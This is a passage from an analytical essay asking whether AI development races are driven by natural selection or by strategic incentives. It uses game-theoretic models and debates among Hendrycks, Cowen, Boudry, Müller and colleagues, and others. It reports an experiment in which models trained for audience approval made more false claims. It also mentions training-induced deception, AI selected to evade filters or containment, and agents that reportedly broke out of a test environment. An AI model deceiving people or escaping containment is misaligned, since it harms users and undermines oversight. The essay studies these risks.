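Growth rates affect market shares only through their ratio. If careful developers grew 2.4-fold and fast ones 3-fold, the shares would be the same as with 1.2 and 1.5. A smaller starting share for fast developers delays the change but does not prevent it. If they begin with 1% of the market instead of 10%, they need about 21 years to reach half.

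The number of developers does not appear in the formula, because nine careful developers with 10% of the market each give the same result as one with 90%. But selection can only favor fast developers if there are some, and a larger number of developers makes that more likely. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of being fast, the chance that at least one is fast is 41% with five developers and 99.5% with 50.

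The number of developers also matters because growth depends partly on luck. Suppose luck makes each developer's yearly growth vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one developer of each kind, the careful one will outgrow the fast one in about one year out of three. With 25 of each kind, all the same size, the careful group will outgrow the fast group in only about one year out of 59. Luck also matters less over time, so a single careful developer has only a 9% chance of a higher average growth rate than a single fast one over ten years. With a handful of leading companies and a few years of data, an observer could easily mistake luck for selection or fail to notice selection that is occurring.

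Ten years is also a long time in this industry. At the growth rates in the main example, the careful share would have fallen only from 90% to 79% in the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Selection among AI models could be faster. If the fast kind gained the same advantage with each generation of models as it gains each year in the main example, and a generation lasted three months, it would catch up in about two and a half years.

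All of this assumes that care slows a developer's growth and that the difference in growth lasts. If customers prefer careful developers, selection favors care instead. But if the assumption holds, selection explains a fall in average care that the wishes of buyers and developers do not explain on their own. Buyers want a newer or cheaper product, each developer wants to go on as it is, and none of them needs to want the fall or even notice it.

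### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for making his case in words instead of with a model. In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models Hendrycks could have used. He also could not see how the paper justified Hendrycks's estimate that the probability of doom was above 80%.

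Cowen argued that a model should assume that, at least at first, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people do not look for ruthless employees, so he doubted they would look for ruthless AI.

The other assumption is that people can give AI systems something like an employment contract. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can get good work from an agent whose interests differ, for instance by tying pay to results. Cowen suggested that people might get the best possible result from an AI that does not mind risk. If an AI shirks altogether, people might stop investing in it, and it would not spread.

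These assumptions weaken the argument only to the extent that people can tell good work from bad. Hendrycks notes that an AI can spread by merely seeming useful, as well as by being so. When people reward a system for answers they believe are true, they also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Contracts have the same weakness, because an employer who can't measure a result can't tie pay to it. A model of the kind Cowen wanted would therefore have to include what buyers can observe.

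The market example can show roughly how such a model might work. Suppose that each year a fraction q of the fast developers cause an accident so bad that they lose all their customers, who move to the remaining developers in proportion to their size. Fast developers then gain ground only while

1.5 × (1 − q) > 1.2

which means while q is below 20%. If more than a fifth of them fail each year, careful developers take over the market. If a tenth fail, fast developers still spread, accidents included.

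In this version, the two explanations also differ on disasters that have never happened. A developer that weighs payoffs can take them into account. Selection responds only to differences in growth, so a danger that has not yet caused losses does not hold back fast developers unless customers, investors or regulators act on it in advance. Selection could therefore make an industry good at avoiding frequent small accidents but leave it exposed to a rare catastrophe.

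### AI as a domestic animal

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a fuller objection to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differential success. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek, obedient animals. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from having puppies, so aggression was a disadvantage.

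Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. But his prediction that the results will be selfish fits a narrower meaning, which they call blind selection, where no intelligent being chooses who reproduces. In their view, AI is domesticated because people control which systems have successors. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

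Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and change in small steps. AI developers copy features from rivals' products and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change and choose it for a purpose.

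Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. If the army knew what it wanted and got it, its goals would explain the danger, and it would add little to say that natural selection favored lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about cocker spaniels. It is simpler to say that people find floppy ears cute than to say that spaniel genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears.

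They then argue that a race between companies need not undo this control, citing two other dangerous technologies. Flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers cared about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although some critics had expected competition to build cheap reactors to erode safety standards.

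These cases show that competition does not always reduce safety, but also what it took to prevent that. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention regulation, liability laws and customers who want safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers do not fully understand how it works. They reply that many uses will bring many kinds of tests, and that breeders managed for millennia without understanding heredity, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

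The breeding objection is strong against Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will become selfish, but much weaker against the market example, in which selection acts on developers. Customers who switch to a newer model help decide which company grows, but they are not trying to make the industry more or less careful. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a case between natural selection and planned breeding, in which people change a breed unintentionally by favoring certain animals. The customers are closer to this than to planned breeding. Their preferences explain each purchase, but selection is still needed to explain the combined effect on the industry.

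### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels addressed the dispute in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" conditions, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The disagreement is about how closely AI's conditions resemble an ecosystem.

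One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites, and parasites that live off other parasites, though nobody selected for them. In a case like this, selection explains results that people's wishes can't. But Tierra's programs have stayed inside a closed environment, and no business relies on them.

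Müller and colleagues think some current methods are getting closer to these conditions. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of AI agents, has a language model write a new version of one of them, and tests the result. The agents also get better at writing code, which can help them improve the system. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people wrote the tests. An agent produces successors largely because it does well at fixing software bugs and solving coding problems that people picked. Boudry is right about this case. If the developers chose different tests, different agents would spread, so what developers want is enough to explain which agents spread.

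Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding AI is much like breeding animals. Selecting cows for milk does not make them harder to control, they argue, but selecting AI for intelligence narrows the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so it is weak evidence about systems that can write software or handle money. Müller and colleagues still need a reason to expect that a more intelligent system will resist control. If developers select for intelligence and lose control as a side effect, selection could explain how that side effect spreads, but not why more intelligent systems are harder to control.

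Müller and colleagues raise another objection that bears more directly on races, which is that AI has many selectors. When a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), hobbyists, companies and rivals can all copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues consider this closer to ecology than to breeding. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, but with many breeders, just as medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction.

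That reply works if the breeders' tastes differ. In an AI race, the buyers who act as breeders may want AI for very different purposes and still all prefer products that are cheaper or come out sooner. That shared preference would give an advantage to developers that skip tests.

The other objection is that selection continues after a developer finishes its work. A company may train a model to be docile, but a social media platform may then pick whichever version holds users' attention longest, and criminals may pick the one that best evades filters. Müller and colleagues add that markets can select for "time-to-market over safety". Boudry grants that this could do harm, but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, where the harm came from people who wanted profit rather than from blind evolution.

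His answer seems right for the platform and the criminals, because they get the trait they were looking for. It is less convincing for time to market. A customer who buys the first good product may not want shorter tests and may be unable to find out how long they were. Selection adds a separate explanation in this case, unless developers cut their tests because they expect customers to buy the first good product.

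Boudry and Müller's group agree more than this exchange might suggest. Boudry also wants to ban the release of AI agents that can copy themselves, and he accepts that imperfect containment would favor the agents best at evading it. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, reports that Müller and colleagues want the "reproduction" of AI to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control. Müller's group is more worried about speed, because AI can pass on improvements that it has acquired or designed, without waiting for a favorable mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. Boudry and Friederich had treated such borrowing as a reason to call AI development less Darwinian. But it may also make AI development faster, and in a race that probably matters more than whether the process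 is called Darwinian.

### The authors' answer

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary for *PNAS*. It came out on 2 July 2026 under the title *Domesticated, not feral*, according to prior probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?* Müller and colleagues published a short reply, which Boudry quotes from in *What Does AI Want?*

Their most general point is that serious experts fear a catastrophe, so governments should take precautions. Boudry objects that precautions can do harm too, and that opposition to nuclear power led to many deaths from air pollution. This argument is about how to act under uncertainty and doesn't settle whether AI races are natural selection.

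They also argue that deception already emerges from training and could give AI "leverage over humans". Boudry replies that a language model only appears to deceive, because it has learned from human writing to continue a story and will produce a liar's words where a liar would fit. He adds that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a released model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. And when AI companies find such behavior, they retrain the model, so deception should be a disadvantage.

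A commenter on Boudry's essay points to a recent incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident counts against the view that today's systems only wait for instructions. But it would be evidence of selection only if the agents that broke out were more likely than others to have successors like themselves.

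Müller and colleagues also argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype" (their observable behavior) because no one will understand their inner workings. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes again that breeders have always worked this way. Yet a developer in a race has less time than a dog breeder, who can live with a dog for years before deciding whether to breed from it. Fluent text may also make an AI system look better than it is.

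Selection explains something that an appeal to "what people want" may leave out. People choose by what they can see, so a hidden trait they would reject can spread along with one they like. Boudry's claim that successful deception does nothing for a model's future holds only if approval doesn't affect later training. It often does, and an experiment from Stanford University shows what can happen as a result.

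### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played the audience of 20 people with different personalities.

In the simpler training method, a model wrote two versions of each message and the audience picked one. El and Zou then discarded the losing version and trained the model on the winning one and the reasoning that had led to it. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. They then tested the trained models against the originals on products, candidates and stories not used in training. Another language model checked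 the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. Each win rate is the percentage of choices in which the audience picked the trained model over the original, so 50% would be a tie. The other figures are the percentages of messages the checker flagged before and after training.

| Setting | Win rate, Qwen and Llama | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
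|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.5% and 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections | 53.0% and 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections | (as above) | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media | 57.5% and 52.4% | Disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media | (as above) | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

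Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one case, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After training with text feedback, the model described it as soft silicone, which the product description did not support. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often after training but spread less disinformation.

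Most of the rates started low and stayed low. The study's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Some headline comparisons also combine results from different tests. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama made that gain under the simpler method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14% rise comes from text feedback. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

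El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, so its advantage extended beyond a simulated audience. But Qwen's results are harder to explain as a side effect of selling better. Under the simpler method, its misrepresentation rate rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its win rate in sales was barely above 50%. Some of the harm may therefore come from this kind of training in general. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of training in general from the effect of selecting messages that win.

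Supporters of the selection explanation can cite the experiment because the training meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The messages varied, the audience chose which messages won, and the winners shaped the next version of the model. The simulated customers wanted a good watch case, but they saw only the pitches, so they could not reward accuracy directly. In Boudry and Friederich's terms this is still domestication, since El and Zou controlled every step. But the experiment shows that breeding for approval can spread a trait, in this case making false claims, that neither the breeder nor the audience wanted.

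Supporters of the incentive explanation can also cite El and Zou's study. It begins with a company that can increase its profits with more persuasive pitches, while the public bears most of the harm from deception. If the trained model wins 56% of choices against an honest one, each company has a reason to use it, and a stronger reason if it expects to lose customers to a rival that does. Yet all of the companies might prefer a market without such models.

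The experiment cannot show which reading is right, because no one in it acts as a developer. To test them, someone would have to show real developers how often their models make false claims and see what they do. If developers fix their models once they know their rivals will do the same, their expectations about rivals were holding them back. If they never look at these figures, and the companies with the most persuasive models simply grow, selection is enough to explain the result.

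## The case that the two explanations are one

El and Zou's experiment fits both explanations, and some writers treat the two as one from the start. The best known is the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he argued that people keep up arrangements they all hate because of the incentives each of them faces. He called these incentives Moloch, after a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

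### Games and survivors

Most of Alexander's fourteen examples are games. In one, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if all the farms pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone has one, each farm earns $700, but a farmer who then disconnects his filter earns $999 while the others earn $699. A farmer gains $299 a month by disconnecting his filter, however many others pollute, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a Nintil blog post that answers the essay point by point, includes these figures.

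Another example is closer to a stag hunt. In an imaginary country, citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone obeys because they expect everyone else to enforce the rule. If they all stopped together, no one would have a reason to start again.

In a few examples, the outcome doesn't depend on anyone making a choice. Rats settle on an island and breed until the island can't feed any more. One group of rats spends its time looking for food instead of making art, so it has more surviving young. After enough generations, no rat makes art, even if no rat ever changed its habits.

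Alexander offers one rule for all these cases. People get a chance to do better in a competition by sacrificing something else they value, and "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." The rule describes the rats well, but the citizens who obey gain no advantage over anyone. Nintil also objects that it is hard to say what value the players sacrifice in a prisoner's dilemma. In the fish-farm story, the rule correctly predicts that the lake becomes polluted, but it gives the wrong reason. The other farmers see how much the first polluter earns and disconnect their own filters, without any of them having to go out of business.

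Alexander names four things that have kept competition from destroying everything people value. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that people can waste them and still survive. Physical limits make some kinds of cruelty unprofitable, since exhausted workers produce less. Companies and politicians have to satisfy customers and voters, at least in part. And people can coordinate through laws, customs and institutions that punish rule-breakers. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination can make up for the loss. A country that withdrew from the competition would still face rivals that had not. He proposes building a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition for good.

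This would work under either explanation, because such a ruler could both punish fast developers and stop them from growing. Anyone proposing a less drastic remedy has to know which process is at work.

### Slightly less selfish

Nintil finds this too pessimistic because Alexander seems to assume that people are completely selfish. If they were only 95% selfish, Nintil argues, they could escape many of these traps. People cooperate with friends and family, usually meet the same people again, and can see a bad outcome coming. In the country of electric shocks, someone could tell their family over dinner that the rule makes no sense. The family would not kill one of their own, and once they knew they all agreed, each could talk to friends until nobody enforced the rule.

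This works because the citizens need only assurance, while the fish farmers need more. Suppose "95% selfish" means that each farmer values another farmer's dollar at five cents. Disconnecting his filter still gains him $299, and it costs 999 other farmers $1 each, which matters to him as much as losing $50. He would keep the filter connected only if he valued their dollars at about 30 cents or more. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer would be careful when its rival was careful only if it gave the rival's payoff at least two-thirds as much weight as its own. In the stag hunt, a weight of 5% lowers the confidence a developer needs in its rival only from 67% to 62%.

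The more people a farmer's pollution harms, the less he has to care about each of them to keep his filter on. With 6,000 other farmers on the lake, counting each dollar they lose as five cents of his own would be just enough. A developer that believed its haste endangered billions of people would need very little concern for each of them to slow down. But concern does not protect a farmer from selection. A farmer who keeps his filter earns $300 a month less than a neighbor who doesn't, and if farmers use their profits to buy more farms, the least concerned will end up owning all the farms on the lake.

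Nintil separately argues that markets are not much like evolution. Evolution responds only to what has already happened, while people who see a shortage or a meteorite coming can prepare for it. They can also agree to stop competing, which the rats could not do. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were fierce rivals until early 2000, when the heads of both companies feared that a financial crash would ruin them and agreed to merge. However, this example shows only that foresight can end competition between two companies, and most industries have more than two.

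### Choices retold as selection

Kristian Rönn's *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, a summary of part of his book *The Darwinian Trap*, describes such cases as examples of selection. Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that reward short-sighted behavior with bad results for everyone. He lists Moloch, multipolar traps, coordination problems and races to the bottom as other names for the same thing. He argues that natural selection can act on companies, countries and ideas as well as animals, if they meet three conditions much like Lewontin's.

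Rönn's main example is overfishing, which he presents as a payoff table in which fisheries that exceed their quotas gain at the expense of those that don't, until the fish run out. He calls the result an inefficient Nash equilibrium, so this much is the incentive explanation. He then adds that natural selection favors the fisheries that break their quotas, and that as these thrive, others adapt by choosing to do the same. But those others are changing their own behavior, and the example doesn't require any fishery to disappear.

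The same is true of his other examples. When one social media platform introduces endless scrolling, its rivals add it too. Scientists at Los Alamos worked on the atomic bomb because they believed they were racing Germany, and that belief would have been enough to motivate them even if no country had ever become stronger or weaker because of its weapons program. Unlike Hendrycks, who uses selection to predict how AI systems will behave, Rönn uses it here to redescribe choices that game theory already explains.

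Selection can still add to what a payoff table explains. The table assumes that players know what is best for them, but fishing companies often don't know how many fish are left or what their rivals will catch. If the companies that happen to catch too much are the ones that grow, the fish will run out even though none of them has worked out its best course.

### Drivers who never chose well

The economist Armen Alchian made this argument about firms in general in 1950, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Economists usually assumed that firms maximize profits, but Alchian argued that firms cannot do so when the future is uncertain, because any decision could turn out in many ways. But firms that lose money eventually close, so an economist can predict what the survivors will be like without assuming that they planned to be that way.

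He compared firms to thousands of drivers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. Eventually, only the drivers on that road are still moving, and they look as though they chose wisely. If the gas stations had been on a different road, the surviving drivers would have been there instead, even though every driver would have made the same choice.

Perhaps the strongest reason to treat the two explanations as one is that they can lead to the same predictions. If short tests make AI developers more successful, the leading developers will eventually be running short tests, whether they chose them for the advantage or had always been in a hurry. A greater reward for careful work would also have the same effect under both explanations, since it would persuade some developers to take more care and help those already careful to grow.

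Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that Alchian's argument works only if successful firms keep doing whatever made them successful and use their profits to grow. Alchian's drivers stay on the road they picked. If they chose a new road at every junction, those who had found gas so far would be no more likely than anyone else to find it next time. Winter and Richard Nelson later called a firm's lasting habits "routines" and gave them the role that genes play in biology.

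The market example in the previous section relied on such routines. If each developer instead tossed a coin every year to decide whether to be careful or fast, the fast ones would still grow more that year, but on average half of the market would be fast in each later year. OpenAI's test periods shrank so much within two years that slow selection among companies probably could not act on them, although companies could still copy the habit from one another.

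### One equation for both

The replicator equation makes the connection between the two explanations exact. Let x be the share of developers that are careful, and suppose that each developer meets rivals at random. Then

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff of careful − payoff of fast)

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when all developers are alike, because there is then no variation for selection to act on. Otherwise, the share of careful developers rises if they do better than the fast ones and falls if they do worse.

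The two payoffs are those a single developer compared in the first section, with x in place of p. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between them is −(1 + x), which is always negative, so the careful share falls from any starting point below 100%. In the stag hunt, the difference is 3x − 2, so the careful share rises if it starts above two-thirds and falls if it starts below.

The variable x is the actual share of developers who are careful, and p was the probability that a developer assigned to its rival being careful. If a developer knows x and meets rivals at random, p equals x, and its best choice is whichever course is spreading among developers.

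Mathematicians have proved more general results of this kind, which Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund present in *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* (1998). A rest point is a set of shares at which nothing changes. If everyone in a population plays the same game, then:

- Every Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy is a rest point.
- If a population stays close to a rest point after any small disturbance, that rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
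- If a population starts with some players on every course and its shares settle down, they settle at a Nash equilibrium.

The first result does not hold in reverse. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only careful developers is at a rest point, because there are no fast developers to spread, but it is not at a Nash equilibrium. If a single fast developer enters, the careful developers' share starts to decline. The third result is also limited, because in some games with three or more courses of action the shares never settle.

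The next table shows the careful share in each round. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each payoff as a growth factor, so a group with a payoff of 3 triples in size before we calculate the new shares.

| Rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, from 90% | Stag hunt, from 70% | Stag hunt, from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 75% | 41% |
| 10 | under 1% | 85% | under 1% |
| 20 | under 1% | 98% | under 1% |

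In the prisoner's dilemma, both explanations predict that every developer ends up going fast. Developers that reason do so at once, while developers that only grow or shrink take several rounds to reach the same result. An observer who saw only that result could not tell which process had produced it.

The stag hunt is different. Suppose every developer is fast and gets 2. Under selection, a developer that becomes careful by chance gets 0, so careful developers die out. Even if 60% of developers became careful by chance, they would lose ground. But developers with foresight can see that they would all get 4 if they were careful, and if each has good assurance about the others, they can all switch on the same day. None of them then gains by switching back. They can do this from any starting point because their choices depend on their expectations, which an agreement can change all at once.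 Selection depends on which developers have been growing, and an agreement cannot change that.

### When mistakes decide

Both all-careful and all-fast are stable in the stag hunt, so the replicator equation can predict which one a population will end up in only if we know where it started. Two 1993 papers gave an answer by letting players make occasional mistakes. In the model by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, players move toward whichever strategy is currently doing better. In Peyton Young's model, they respond to a sample of what others did in the past. In both models, if mistakes are rare, a population playing a game like the stag hunt spends almost all its time, in the very long run, in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

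In a symmetrical game with two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to make either one. With those odds, being careful in our stag hunt is worth 2 on average and going fast is worth 2.5, so going fast is risk-dominant even though both developers prefer to be careful together.

The reason is that leaving the good equilibrium, where all developers are careful, takes fewer simultaneous mistakes than leaving the bad one, where all are fast. Suppose there are 30 developers. If all are careful, about 10 must go fast by mistake in the same round before going fast becomes the better choice. If all are fast, about 20 must be careful by mistake before being careful becomes the better choice. If each developer has a 10% chance of a mistake, 10 or more will make one in the same round roughly once in 2,000 rounds, and 20 or more will do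 so billions of times less often. The population will therefore leave the good equilibrium occasionally but almost never leave the bad one.

Changing the payoffs can reverse this. Being careful becomes risk-dominant once its threshold drops below one half. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer that was careful alone got 0, and raising that payoff above 1 would be enough.

These results are little help in predicting an AI race over the next few years. If a round is the six months between two major AI releases, 2,000 rounds last a thousand years. Developers can also talk to each other, which the players in these models cannot, so they may recognize a rival's lapse as a mistake and stay careful. The results are more useful for judging how fragile an agreement would be without such communication.

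### A race among a hundred developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used these methods to model an AI race. Pairs of developers from a population of 100 race toward a breakthrough that is W rounds away and brings the winner a prize B. In each round, they also share an income b from their existing products. A careful developer pays c per round. A fast developer saves this cost and works s times as quickly, so it needs only W/s rounds.

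A developer that goes fast runs two risks. It has a probability p_r of suffering a setback and losing everything it has gained. In each round it also has a probability p_fo of being caught going fast, and if caught it earns nothing from its products that round. In the main example, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000.

Some developers are always careful and others are always fast. A third, conditional kind is careful in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

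When the breakthrough is only 100 rounds away, the prize matters far more than the income or the cost of care, so we can measure payoffs as multiples of the prize per round. Two careful developers average 0.5 each. A fast developer racing a careful one finishes in two-thirds of the time the careful one would take, so it gets 1.5 multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. Two fast developers each get half of that. This table gives the payoffs for four levels of risk, ignoring the income and the cost of care.

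| Risk of a setback | Both careful | Careful alone | Fast alone | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Han and colleagues distinguish three zones. Fast developers spread when the risk is below 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, and everyone in the race is better off for it. Careful and conditional developers spread when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Fast developers also spread between these limits, in what the paper calls the dilemma zone, but there developers would be better off if they were all careful. The lower limit is the risk at which two careful developers do as well as two fast ones. The upper limit is the risk at which going fast stops being risk-dominant.

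Both of our games fall within the dilemma zone. At a risk of 60%, going fast is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 75%, a developer gets 0.50 by matching a careful rival and 0.38 by going fast, so the game is a stag hunt. The boundary between them is 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. At a risk of 75%, two developers that were each confident the other would be careful would both be careful, and neither would want to stop. But in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), an earlier draft of the same work, the simulated population spent 81% of its time with every developer going fast at that risk, and almost none at a risk of 90%.

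The two explanations give different forecasts from the same payoffs only in this narrow range. Below it, assurance would not help, and developers would need some penalty for going fast. Above it, care spreads without assurance or a penalty.

When the breakthrough is near, conditional developers do not change these limits, because they are careful in the first round and lose the race to a fast rival. With more than two teams in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where care spreads disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include a fast team that wins.

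When the breakthrough is a million rounds away, the prize hardly matters. Careful and conditional developers then usually do better, and the chance of being found out matters more than speed. Han and colleagues find cases in which care spreads too far, so that regulators should encourage more risk. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. Their advice therefore depends on the assumption that developers bear the harm themselves.

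The payoffs also overstate how well conditional developers do in a long race. A conditional developer facing a fast rival is unsafe in every round but the first. Han and colleagues assume that the risk of a setback rises with the share of unsafe rounds, but their payoff table applies this risk only to developers that are always fast. The finding that the conditional strategy works well when fast developers are hard to detect depends partly on this omission.

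### Copying without elimination

Nobody in the model goes out of business. There are 100 developers at the beginning and 100 at the end. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and may copy that developer's strategy. The probability that it does so is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where β measures how strongly success affects copying. If β is 0.1, a developer copies another that is doing equally well half the time. If the other's payoff is higher by 10, it copies 73% of the time, and if it is lower by 10, it copies 27% of the time. Very occasionally, a developer tries a new strategy at random.

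Models like this are common in evolutionary game theory, where "evolution" often means that people imitate success. Han and colleagues wrote in their 2019 draft that natural selection preferred safe strategies above a certain risk level, and in the later version that developers were more likely to imitate those strategies. The formula for that risk level did not change, and the later wording is more accurate. Given its assumptions, the model is good evidence that a fast approach could spread through an industry, but it is no evidence that careful developers would be displaced.

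Imitation and selection can produce the same curve. Suppose that each developer looks at one rival at random and copies it only if it is doing better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In a large population, the share of developers using each strategy then follows the replicator equation, just as it would if no developer changed its strategy but the successful ones grew and the others shrank. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that there are good reasons to imitate in this way.

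Imitation falls between the two explanations, because an imitator chooses for its own benefit but bases the choice on results others have already had. If every developer is fast, imitators will never discover that they would all do better by being careful, because the first developer to be careful gets the worst result in the industry and nobody copies it.

### Where the accounts part

Developers with foresight can also commit themselves to being careful. In the stag hunt, suppose A deposits money worth 2.5 to it, which it will lose if it goes fast. Going fast now gives A at most 0.5, so it will be careful whatever B does. B can see this and does best by being careful too. Both get 4, and A keeps its deposit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same deposit would make A careful but leave B free to go fast and get 5, so A should agree to make the deposit only if B makes one too. Selection has no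 equivalent unless the commitment itself helps a developer grow, because a deposit can't persuade a rival that never looks at it.

A developer choosing what to do compares its payoff with what it would get by acting differently, whereas selection favors developers whose payoffs are higher than their rivals'. This difference matters little in a large population, where one developer barely affects the rest, but it can matter in AI because there are only a few leading developers.

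Suppose four developers play a stag hunt, each racing against the other three in turn. If all are careful, each gets an average payoff of 4. If one goes fast, its payoff drops to 3, but the other three now each meet two careful rivals and one fast one, so they average only 2.67. Selection favors the fast developer because it grows faster than the others, even though a developer seeking the highest payoff for itself would have stayed careful. With four developers or fewer, a single fast one always outgrows the rest in this game. With six, at least five must be careful for care to spread. With 100, at least 68 must be, which is close to the two-thirds threshold in the replicator equation.

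Mark Schaffer made a similar point about firms in 1989. He showed that when firms are few enough to affect each other's profits, those that maximize profits are not always the best survivors. This weakens Alchian's case in the kind of industry that builds the leading AI models. It also means that an agreement that suits every developer that signed it could still reward one that breaks it out of carelessness or spite.

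A further difference arises when developers value something other than growth. Suppose they fear disaster, so their preferences put them in a stag hunt, while their sales follow a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive explanation then predicts that they could all be careful if they trusted one another. Selection predicts that a newcomer without their fears would take the market from them. Both predictions can be correct, the first for the first few years and the second for later. The two explanations are the same only if a developer's payoff is also what makes it grow.

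Even then, the replicator equation gives only careful companies' share of the market, not what changed it. Suppose that ten companies of equal size build AI, that nine of them are careful, and that a few years later careful companies have only half of the market. Four of the nine may have switched from careful to fast, with all ten companies still equal in size. Or all nine may have stayed careful while the tenth grew as large as the nine combined. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what each company did and how much it grew.

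## Would a developer slow down if its rivals did?

A company's record can show that it sped up when its rivals did, but seldom whether it would slow down if they did, because the rivals have not slowed down. Sonja Amadae, a professor and critic of game theory, advises people caught in a prisoner's dilemma to ask whether they would cooperate if the other side already had. Her advice appears in the Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, which summarizes an interview with her.

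Whether a developer would slow down if its rivals did determines whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a developer goes fast when its rival does, so we can't tell them apart by watching developers race. Only when the rival is careful does behavior differ, because a developer in a stag hunt then slows down too, while one in a prisoner's dilemma takes the lead. In a stag hunt, a developer therefore needs only assurance that its rivals will slow down, but in a prisoner's dilemma it needs a penalty or some other change in its payoffs.

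In a stag hunt, even a developer that cares only about itself would slow down if its rivals did. Amadae thinks that people who would do this are no longer purely strategic, but a purely strategic developer's choice depends on how much it would gain by going fast alone.

### How dangerous building has to be

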